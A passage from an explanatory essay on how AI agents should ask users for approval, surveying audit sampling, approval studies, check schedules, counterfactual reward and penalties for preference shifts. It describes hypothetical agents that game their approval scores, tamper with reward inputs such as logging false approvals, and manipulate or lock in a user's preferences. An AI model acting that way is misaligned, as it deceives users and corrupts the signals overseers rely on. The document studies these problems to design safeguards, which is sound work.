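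Checking only the purchases Ruth approved would miss most of the problem, because the error is among those she never saw. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in LinkedIn job postings that an AI model labelled for a statistical analysis. Cases the model failed to flag caused an estimated 91% of the bias (90% interval 58% to 99%), yet many researchers check only the flagged cases.

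Random checks can also give an agent a reason to raise doubtful cases itself. In the oversight scheme of *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), an AI auditor flags answers that it thinks need review, and each unflagged answer also has a fixed chance of going to a judge. The auditor receives a penalty for any error found through this random review. An assistant that received a similar penalty for purchases it wrongly dropped would have less to gain from avoiding a question, but too large a penalty would make it ask about everything.

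### What the weighting assumes

The audit restores the 82% only under several conditions:

- the list of 200 dropped purchases is complete;
- every purchase on it could be picked, with a known probability;
- the assistant can't influence the draw or change the request because it is an audit;
- Ruth answers the audit questions as carefully and truthfully as the developer assumes.

For a personal assistant, the first condition is the hardest to meet. The software can record a purchase the assistant considered and rejected, but not a restaurant the assistant never looked up. The restored figure therefore describes only the options the assistant considered, which may be a narrow selection of what Ruth would have liked.

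The last condition rules out framing effects. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that the argument doesn't cover systematic errors in the audits. Even with perfect sampling, if a favourable wording led Ruth to approve 9 of the 20 instead of 6, the weights would turn those answers into a misleading estimate of 85%.

An audit also doesn't reveal where a preference came from. Suppose that after a year of unrequested purchases, Ruth wants 120 of the 200 things the assistant drops. She would then say yes to about 12 of the 20 audited purchases, and the estimate would rise to 88%. The estimate would accurately reflect what she wants now, but it wouldn't show that the assistant's own behaviour caused the change.

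An ordinary 95% interval assumes that somebody looks at the data only once, so it can also mislead a company that watches the audit results as they arrive. Ameur and colleagues simulated an observer who recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true value at every step in only 53.5% of runs, compared with 99.5% for a wider interval designed for repeated inspection. That second interval's guarantee requires a stable target, meaning an agent that doesn't change and tasks drawn independently, so the guarantee doesn't hold if Ruth's preferences are shifting.

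Weights that give a correct average don't always make the answers better training data. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, found that the bias from letting a learner choose its own examples can help it generalise. A developer can therefore use the weights to measure how often Ruth approves, and test separately whether training with them improves the assistant's predictions.

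### When users write the rules

The user, rather than the agent or the developer, could decide when the agent should ask. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in the software industry and who supervised an assistant through one simulated day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were needed for its assigned tasks, and seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond those tasks: calling the airport, buying travel insurance, deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, posting publicly about the trip, buying a lounge pass and reading private messages.

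One group of 34 participants approved or refused each action. For another 44, a language model reviewed the actions first, let 8 through and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreach actions. The remaining 35 wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically. The action descriptions were the same for all three groups.

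| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

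The rules decided few of the actions in advance. Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went to the participants for approval. They approved 133, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

Broad categories explain some of the "ask" rules. Someone who wants the assistant to pay for an airport ride but not a lounge pass can't express that with a single rule about spending. But 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, even though both actions in that category were overreach and "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. That choice was reasonable, since participants didn't know what requests would come.

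### What Yan's result can and can't explain

The experiment compares whole designs that differ in several ways. People with their own rules had made general decisions beforehand, saw fewer harmless requests and could block a whole category. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, or a request may have seemed acceptable because it came through a rule they had chosen. The data can't separate these explanations.

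Selection also raises the 66.8% approval rate, because people who wrote "never" weren't asked about the actions they were most likely to refuse. This can't explain the whole difference, because when automatic decisions are included, 60.4% of overreach actions went ahead under user-written rules, compared with 40.3% when people were asked about every action.

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the rule-writing group alone. Among participants recruited before that change, the gap between rule-writing and per-action approval was 25 points, so the later recruitment doesn't seem to have produced the result. However, only 16 people in that earlier sample wrote rules.

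People who handled all 18 requests approved the least overreach, and those with their own rules approved the most (10.9). If fatigue alone explained approvals, the people who faced the most requests would have approved the most. But the task took about 11 minutes, and the decline among Anthropic's testers was clearest after 50 or more requests, so fatigue may still matter over a working day. Yan's result suggests that reducing the number of requests doesn't by itself make people review them better.

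Some of the approvals may also have reflected what people wanted. All 31 rule-writers who saw the request to call the airport approved it, and buying insurance for $12 is not reckless. Yan defines overreach relative to the assigned task, so an action the user didn't request can count as overreach even if she welcomes it. Participants also had little reason to be strict, because none of their real money or messages were at stake.

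The participants' changes of mind are more troubling for an agent that learns from approvals. Before the day began, participants answered general questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to such a question later received a request for the action, and in 24 of them the person approved it. In those 24 cases, an agent that learned from the earlier answers would infer the opposite of one that learned from the log. The participants may have reconsidered after seeing the details, or the later form of the question may have swayed them. Even if the user controls the trigger and everyone sees identical descriptions, it remains unclear which answer reflects what she wants.

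### Confirmation on a schedule

A developer can also set when the user checks the agent's work. Many agents run a whole task and show the result only at the end, so one early mistake can ruin all the later steps. Checking every step avoids this but takes time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate a schedule between these extremes.

The model uses the probability that each step is correct and the time needed to confirm the work, find an error and redo the steps that followed it. If each step succeeds with probability 0.91, twelve steps all succeed with probability 0.91¹² = 0.32. The method works backwards from the end of the task, finding the next check that minimises the expected time remaining from each point. For a 16-step task, it recommends a check after almost every step if each has at most a 70% chance of success, and a single check at the end if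 each has a 99% chance.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person tried both the calculated schedule and a single check at the end. The schedule cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. Most of the gain came from errors early in the task, where the schedule saved about 29%, but it took 4.5% longer when errors came late.

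These tasks had right and wrong answers, and the model assumes that a person who checks will recognise an error. Preferences are less clear. In a preliminary study with real agents, two participants overlooked the agent's questionable choice of a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links. Whether that choice is an error depends on what the person wants, which is what Ruth's assistant is trying to learn. The time saved doesn't show that a schedule gives an agent better evidence of preferences.

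A calculated schedule prevents the agent from choosing a convenient moment to ask, provided that the agent can't affect the numbers used to calculate it. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating each step's success probability as the agent works. If Ruth's careless approvals counted as successes, the schedule would include fewer checks, and the agent's history would again determine how often she looked. They propose that future work study mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

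They also simulated checks at random steps. At the best frequency, random checks took only slightly longer than the calculated schedule in all three tasks. This suggests that a developer could make some checks random for audits, and use the known probabilities to weight the answers, without wasting much of the user's time.

### Screens that describe consequences

A schedule sets when Ruth looks, but it doesn't control what she is shown. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action about to happen, and the consequence of that action given the earlier steps. In the invoice example, the screen shows that the attachment contains data from the raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it. The user can open the records behind this statement. She has to judge for herself whether the action breaks her restriction,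 because the screen doesn't include that judgment.

A study of 80 volunteers compared the screen with three others, with 20 volunteers for each. Each volunteer made decisions about 12 requests, half of which broke the stated restriction.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
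| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the study doesn't establish that the arrangement helps. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

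More informative screens also make each approval better evidence. If half the requests are unsafe, a request approved on the short screen has a 0.63 probability of respecting the restriction, compared with 0.78 for one approved on the consequence screen. An agent learning from the consequence screen's log would see fewer false approvals, though still many.

This design also limits the agent's ability to frame the facts, because they come from the monitor's records, but the developer still has to choose how to present them. It doesn't affect which requests reach the user or how her preferences develop. It also depends on the monitor, which detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test without participants. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a confident summary even when it is wrong, and they recommend testing whether reviewers notice false summaries.

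Neither study tested the two designs together. Zhou and colleagues measured time to a correct result, while Hossain and colleagues measured whether people approved the right requests. A developer could use a schedule to decide when to pause and a consequence screen to present each decision. But the more informative screen took twice as long as the short one, so checks that are worthwhile with a quick prompt might be too frequent with a detailed one. Violations are also much rarer in ordinary use than in the study, and people may stop reading even a good screen when nearly every request is harmless.

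### Needless questions and missed ones

A fixed rule applies even when the agent already knows the answer, so it can force pointless questions like the standard agent's trip to the mother in the gridworld. *How²* (2025) tested such a rule by making a language-model agent ask a teacher for instructions at the start of every new task. The agent asked for help more often and its success rate rose slightly, but the increase in success was small enough to be due to chance.

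If a rule sent Ruth all 200 doubtful purchases, she would refuse 140 and approve the 60 she wants. If each interruption counts as a loss of 1 point, the rule is worthwhile only if missing a wanted purchase counts as a loss of more than 200/60, or about 3.3 points. Auditing 20 of the purchases has the same ratio of harm to benefit with a tenth of the interruptions, and it also corrects the approval rate. The audit may therefore be justified even when asking about all 200 would be a nuisance.

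Rules also leave out questions that nobody thought to require. No sensible rule about price or risk would have made the agent in the *Morae* study mention the flavours of sparkling water, so an agent that notices such a choice should be free to ask about it.

Yan suggests letting an agent propose narrower rules based on repeated answers, with the user confirming each one. For example, a rule could allow messages to one recipient but still require the agent to ask about new ones. This would reduce needless questions, but the proposals would come from the approval log and could inherit its errors. Basing them partly on random audits would be safer. Yan also suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. An agent that learns from this system shouldn't count silence as approval, since the user may not have seen the countdown.

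A developer can combine fixed rules with some freedom for the agent by logging why each question was asked. Ruth's assistant could ask about flavours whenever it judged this useful and act on her answer. The company would then use only the questions produced by a fixed trigger or a random draw to estimate her approval rate and compare versions of the assistant. This keeps the assistant's extra questions from distorting the measurements directly, but they can still tire Ruth or get her into the habit of agreeing, which would affect her answers to the questions that are counted. A weekly limit would reduce this risk, but the assistant would occasionally have to skip a useful question.

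## Objectives that give the agent no credit for influencing the user

A rule about questions doesn't stop the assistant from changing Ruth's tastes through its bookings. If her later approvals count towards its score, it still has a reason to change them. A developer can remove that reason by judging the assistant by preferences its actions can't affect, leaving its influence on her out of the calculation, or deducting points for that influence.

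### Scoring by the answer the user would have given

Armstrong and colleagues explain the first idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change that reward. If it is told to maximise the reward that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. The instruction could instead refer to the reward that would have been there in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what that reward would have been.

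This is *counterfactual reward learning*. The designer chooses a default policy π₀. In each possible world μ, the right reward function is the one the agent would have learned by following that default:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h), summed over the possible histories h.

The process is uninfluenceable because the agent's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side, so they can't change which reward function belongs to which world.

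For escalation, the default can be a query policy, such as asking Ruth a neutral question with nothing preselected. The assistant may ask in other ways, but it still serves the preference she would have expressed under the default. In the household supplies example, a point for each approval gave the assistant a reason to use the favourable wording. Under the counterfactual score, automatic purchases earn credit only if Ruth would have said yes to the neutral question, so the assistant gains nothing by talking her into them.

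If the assistant does use the favourable wording, it has to infer how the user would have answered the neutral question. In that example, 45 people in 100 agree to the neutral question and 75 to the favourable one. If everyone who agrees to the neutral wording would also agree to the favourable one, 45 of those 75 people, or 60%, would have agreed to the neutral question. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, only 20 of the 75, or 27%, would have. Showing each wording to a random half of users reveals how many agree to each, but not how many would agree to both. The assistant can avoid this problem by asking the neutral question and using her actual answer.

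The results also depend on how good the default is. In Armstrong and colleagues' gridworld, the mother's answer counted as correct only because the default was to walk to her. If the default had been to walk to the father, the agent that asked him when the parents' answers were independent would have had a true score of 5.2 instead of 2.45. Similarly, if the default form has the box for extra legroom already ticked, the assistant will act on whatever preference the tick produces. If the default never asks about purchases under €50, it provides no answers about them.

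A default can also discard an improvement in the user's judgement. Suppose the default question offers sparkling water without listing the flavours. If the assistant lists them and Ruth picks lemon, her choice counts only as evidence of what she would have said without the list. The designer could add the list to the default, but would have to foresee every such case.

### Reward tampering and causal diagrams

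The envelope belongs to a wider problem called *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Ruth's assistant would tamper with the function if it edited its stored description of her tastes, and with the inputs if it entered false approvals in the log. The paper describes design principles that keep each kind of tampering from becoming an *instrumental goal*, something an agent pursues because it helps with its main objective. One principle is counterfactual reward. Another is to judge future outcomes by the current reward function, so that the agent gains nothing by replacing it.

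A reader commenting on a post in which Armstrong compares this approach with his own suggested a parallel with medical trials. An uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient, while a process that is only unriggable, such as choosing which parent to ask when their answers are independent, is like a treatment that has no effect on average.

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with *causal influence diagrams*. These show the agent's actions, its reward and everything in between, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. For a request to Ruth, a small diagram looks like this:

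```
request ─────────────────→ approval ───→ reward
   │                          ↑
   └───✕───→ preference ──────┘
```

The request affects her approval directly, through its content and wording. It can also change her preference, which then affects her approval. If both effects count towards the reward, the assistant has a reason to change her preference.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes giving the agent credit only for effects that travel along permitted paths. The cross marks the arrow that the calculation leaves out. In reality, the request can still change Ruth along that path.

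Counterfactual reward alone doesn't always remove the incentive to influence the user. Farquhar and colleagues note that earlier work on it assumes that whatever the agent might tamper with affects only the reward. Ruth's preferences also affect whether a booking goes ahead, because she has to approve it. If she would have wanted a refundable fare under the default but is about to refuse one today, an assistant judged by the default answer gains by persuading her to accept it.

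### Having no reason to change someone

To work out the credit for an action a, a path-specific objective imagines that the user's preferences Z had developed as they would after a default action a₀:

credit(a) = U(a, Z(a₀)).

Suppose the assistant earns one point per approval and will make ten requests for a roomier seat. With plain wording, which is the default action, Ruth approves each request with probability 0.4. The assistant could add a talk about comfort to the first request. This wouldn't affect her first answer, but it would make her want roomier seats, so she would approve each of the other nine requests with probability 0.7.

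| How the assistant is scored | Plain wording | Comfort talk |
|---|---|---|
| Every approval counts | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| No credit for effects through her preferences | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Every approval counts, minus 5 points if her tastes change | 4.0 | 1.7 |

The path-specific score gives the assistant no reason to change Ruth's tastes, but the score with a deduction gives it a reason to prevent them from changing. If her colleague Daniel were about to persuade her over lunch that the seats are worth the money, an assistant with the second score would gain 2.7 points in approvals and lose 5 to the deduction, so it would do better to keep the two from having lunch together. An assistant with the path-specific score would gain nothing by interfering.

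Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which is worth 10, while the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its credit as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person has fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Likewise, the assistant could book roomier seats if Ruth came to like them by herself. A drawback is that the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

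Removing the credit for one path of influence leaves the credit for the others. Suppose the comfort talk also raises the chance of approving the first request from 0.4 to 0.6, purely through its wording. The credit for giving the talk is then 0.6 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.2, compared with 4.0 without it. The assistant gives the talk to gain the extra 0.2 points, and Ruth's tastes change just as much as if it had been trying to change them. To prevent this, the designer would have to remove the credit for wording as well.

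### When side effects are harmful

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example, because a designer may have no defensible way to rank them. Removing an agent's incentive to control something delicate makes the agent safe only if the delicate thing is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. They compare something delicate but stable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed the right way in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

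They admit that stability is hard to prove. Stability fails, for instance, if the articles a reader finds most interesting also radicalise her. A recommender whose only objective is to interest her today will show them anyway. Ruth's taste for roomier seats seems unstable in this sense, since it grows with every comfortable flight.

They tested their method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated readers' interests as delicate, meaning the recommender should get no credit for changing them, but allowed it to try to earn readers' loyalty to the site. When population-based training compared recommenders, it scored them as if they had not affected readers' interests. Over 100 runs, this reduced the change in interests without noticeably harming accuracy or affecting loyalty, and it added less than 15% to the training time. Interests still drifted, because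 the simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they see, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Accurate recommenders cause more drift, even with no incentive to change interests, because they show readers the same topics more often.

The designer also needs to know how preferences would have developed after the default action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how preferences normally change, or assuming they stay the same. The last option is the easiest, but it works only where preferences are unlikely to change much.

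Experiments generally can't measure a path-specific effect over more than one step. A flight in a roomier seat affects Ruth's tastes and also leaves her with less money for the next booking. To count the second effect without the first, a researcher would need to observe Ruth after she had paid for the seat, but with tastes that had developed as if she had never sat in it. A simulation can create this situation if its assumptions about her are right. For real users, designers would have to rely on approximations, observe preferences, and decide which of them are delicate.

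### Predicting and penalising shifts in recommenders

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) took the other approach in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalising the system for influencing users. Recommenders had begun to optimise for long-term engagement, and the researchers wanted companies to predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it.

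Their method starts with records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. A neural network estimates a user's preferences at the next step from her history. An assumed rule converts these preferences into a probability for each choice, and training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices get high probability. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it pick the next list of items, have the model predict the user's choice, add that choice to her history and repeat.

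They then compare the predicted preferences with a baseline they consider safe, which is either the user's initial preferences or the preferences she would develop if she saw random recommendations, a stand-in for having no recommender. They measure the shift by taking the value of her chosen items under her current preferences and subtracting their value under the safe ones. If Ruth's seats were worth 50 under her current preferences and 20 under the safe ones, the shift would be 30. Subtracting a multiple of this shift from the recommender's reward is equivalent, after rescaling, to giving the recommender credit for items that the user would also have valued under the safe preferences.

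The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict once they had certain tastes, so a recommender could gain by shifting users toward those tastes. Each number below is a total over the simulated interaction.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
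| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but from items that users would have slightly disliked by either safe standard. With the penalty, engagement fell by about 30% and the values by those two standards rose sharply. Some of that rise is to be expected because training rewarded the recommender for exactly those values, so the drop in engagement is more informative.

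These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people, so the researchers repeated the long-term training using only the learned user model. The penalised recommender then scored 15.52 on the sum of the three measures under the users' true preferences, and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised one's score at 7.17, more than twice its true value. A company relying on such a model could identify the worse recommender but greatly underestimate how bad it was.

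Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are more complex than the ones they simulated, and that the rule linking preferences to choices would be hard for designers to specify. But even with a somewhat inaccurate rule, their model predicted preferences about as well as a method built with knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences changed.

Later work on the idea is mostly theoretical. In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues treated this penalty and path-specific objectives as closely related to one general objective. They showed that the general objective could still lead to undesirable influence, and they proposed two alternatives.

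### Three objectives and the careful user

That general objective is *natural-shift reward*. It scores each step by the preferences the user would have had at that point if the agent had done nothing:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no action) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Careful Ruth scores each question at +2 and each unrequested action at −4, while hands-off Ruth scores them at +1 and +5. Without the assistant, Ruth would stay careful, so natural-shift reward uses her careful scores. Over ten steps, it gives 20 for always asking and −40 for never asking, so the assistant asks.

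In this case the objective matches initial reward, but it avoids lock-in when people change by themselves. Suppose Ruth would have become hands-off after five steps anyway. The assistant does best by asking five times and then acting freely five times, which scores 5 × 2 + 5 × 5 = 35, while always asking scores 15. But it would do the same if a month of pushy advertising had made her hands-off, because the objective allows any change that would happen without the assistant. The objective also gives no credit for helping her change for the better. An assistant with this objective would still make the reluctant poet write, since he would have kept his ambition if it had done nothing.

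*Constrained real-time reward* scores each step by the user's preferences at that step, but it allows only policies under which those preferences are as likely to develop in each possible way as they would be if the agent took no action. A policy of never asking changes Ruth's preferences, so the constraint excludes it. Asking doesn't change them in this example, so the assistant is allowed to ask every time, which scores 20.

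That depends on questions having no effect on her. If each question had a 1% chance of making her hands-off, the probabilities would no longer match and the constraint would forbid asking too, so the assistant could not act. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examined, this objective selected only inaction.

Their other proposal, *unambiguous desirability*, allows a policy to change the user if every reward function she could come to have rates the policy at least as highly as inaction. Always asking passes because it scores 20 by Ruth's careful preferences and 10 by her hands-off ones, while doing nothing scores 0 by both. Never asking fails because it scores −40 by her careful preferences. The test doesn't need a common scale for the two sets of scores, because it compares the policy with inaction separately under each set of preferences.

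It is more permissive than it first appears. If the assistant makes k unrequested purchases in ten steps and asks at the others, the totals are:

- 2(10 − k) − 4k = 20 − 6k by her careful preferences;
- (10 − k) + 5k = 10 + 4k by her hands-off preferences.

Both totals are at least 0 when k is at most 3. Three purchases and seven questions score 2 and 22, so this plan passes, even though the first purchase permanently changes Ruth. The value of the questions makes up for the purchases that careful Ruth objects to. Carroll and colleagues add a condition called Pareto efficiency, which rejects a plan if another acceptable plan is better by one reward function and no worse by any other. Both zero and three purchases meet this condition, because each extra purchase lowers one total and raises the other.

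In other situations, only inaction passes the test. Suppose Ruth is on a flight and can't answer, so the assistant can only buy something or do nothing. Careful Ruth gives the purchase −4 and hands-off Ruth gives it +5, so the purchase fails the test. The same happened with Bob, because the conspiracy theories he later favours go against his original preferences.

Preferences that the user never develops can also exclude a policy. The test counts every reward function she could reach under some policy, including policies the assistant would never follow. Suppose constant pestering could turn Ruth into someone who values every question and every purchase at −1. Any plan that includes an action would score below 0 by those preferences, so the assistant would have to do nothing, even though it would never have pestered her. A designer could leave out such unlikely preferences, but deciding which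 ones to exclude is the kind of judgement the test was supposed to avoid.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes, developers may need to ask whether to build the system at all. That is sensible for a recommender that might radicalise people, but harder to accept for a travel assistant, whose user may miss a flight while the assistant does nothing.

### Letting users limit how they are influenced

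In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran argue that influence is unavoidable and that designers should limit it rather than try to eliminate it. Their agent maximises an estimate of the user's well-being, but only through policies that satisfy a set of *meta-preferences*, the user's preferences about how her own preferences and beliefs may change. Besides constraints on regret and on conflict between layers of preference, they propose one called *bounded influence*. It limits how much the user's expected preferences under the agent's policy can differ from those under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total over time.

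This would solve the problem of the slightly influential questions. If careful Ruth counts as 0, hands-off Ruth counts as 1, and each question has a 1% chance of changing her, always asking produces a total difference of 0.53 over ten steps. Never asking changes her at the first step and produces a total of 10. A limit of 1 would therefore allow always asking and rule out never asking. The baseline could also be something other than inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, and a developer could similarly compare Ruth's assistant with a competent human travel agent.

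One weakness of the formula is that it compares only expected preferences. If an action is equally likely to push Ruth's preferences a long way in either of two opposite directions, her expected preference stays the same and the formula detects no influence. This is again the difference between unriggable and uninfluenceable processes. A designer could fix this weakness by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes instead of the average.

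Bounded influence also measures how much a person changes, whatever the cause, so it treats a good record and constant interruptions alike if both make Ruth equally willing to delegate. Another proposed constraint, *epistemic integrity*, distinguishes some of these cases by requiring that errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences don't increase, on average, over time. An assistant that won Ruth's trust by showing her only its easiest bookings would violate this constraint, but one that wore her down with questions might not, because she could give up and delegate without believing anything false.

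Kanwal and Tran report no experiments on the proposal, and they leave open how to represent preferences, measure the differences, set the limits and choose the baseline. They also accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone is already on a harmful course, such as addiction.

For the limits to express Ruth's own wishes, somebody has to ask her what they should be, and her answer, like any other, will depend on how the question is worded. The assistant could also influence her to change her mind, and if it gains from looser limits, it would have a reason to persuade her to loosen them. The developer would therefore need to ask her before the first booking, using a form whose wording and timing the assistant can't control, and use the same form whenever she wants to change her answer.
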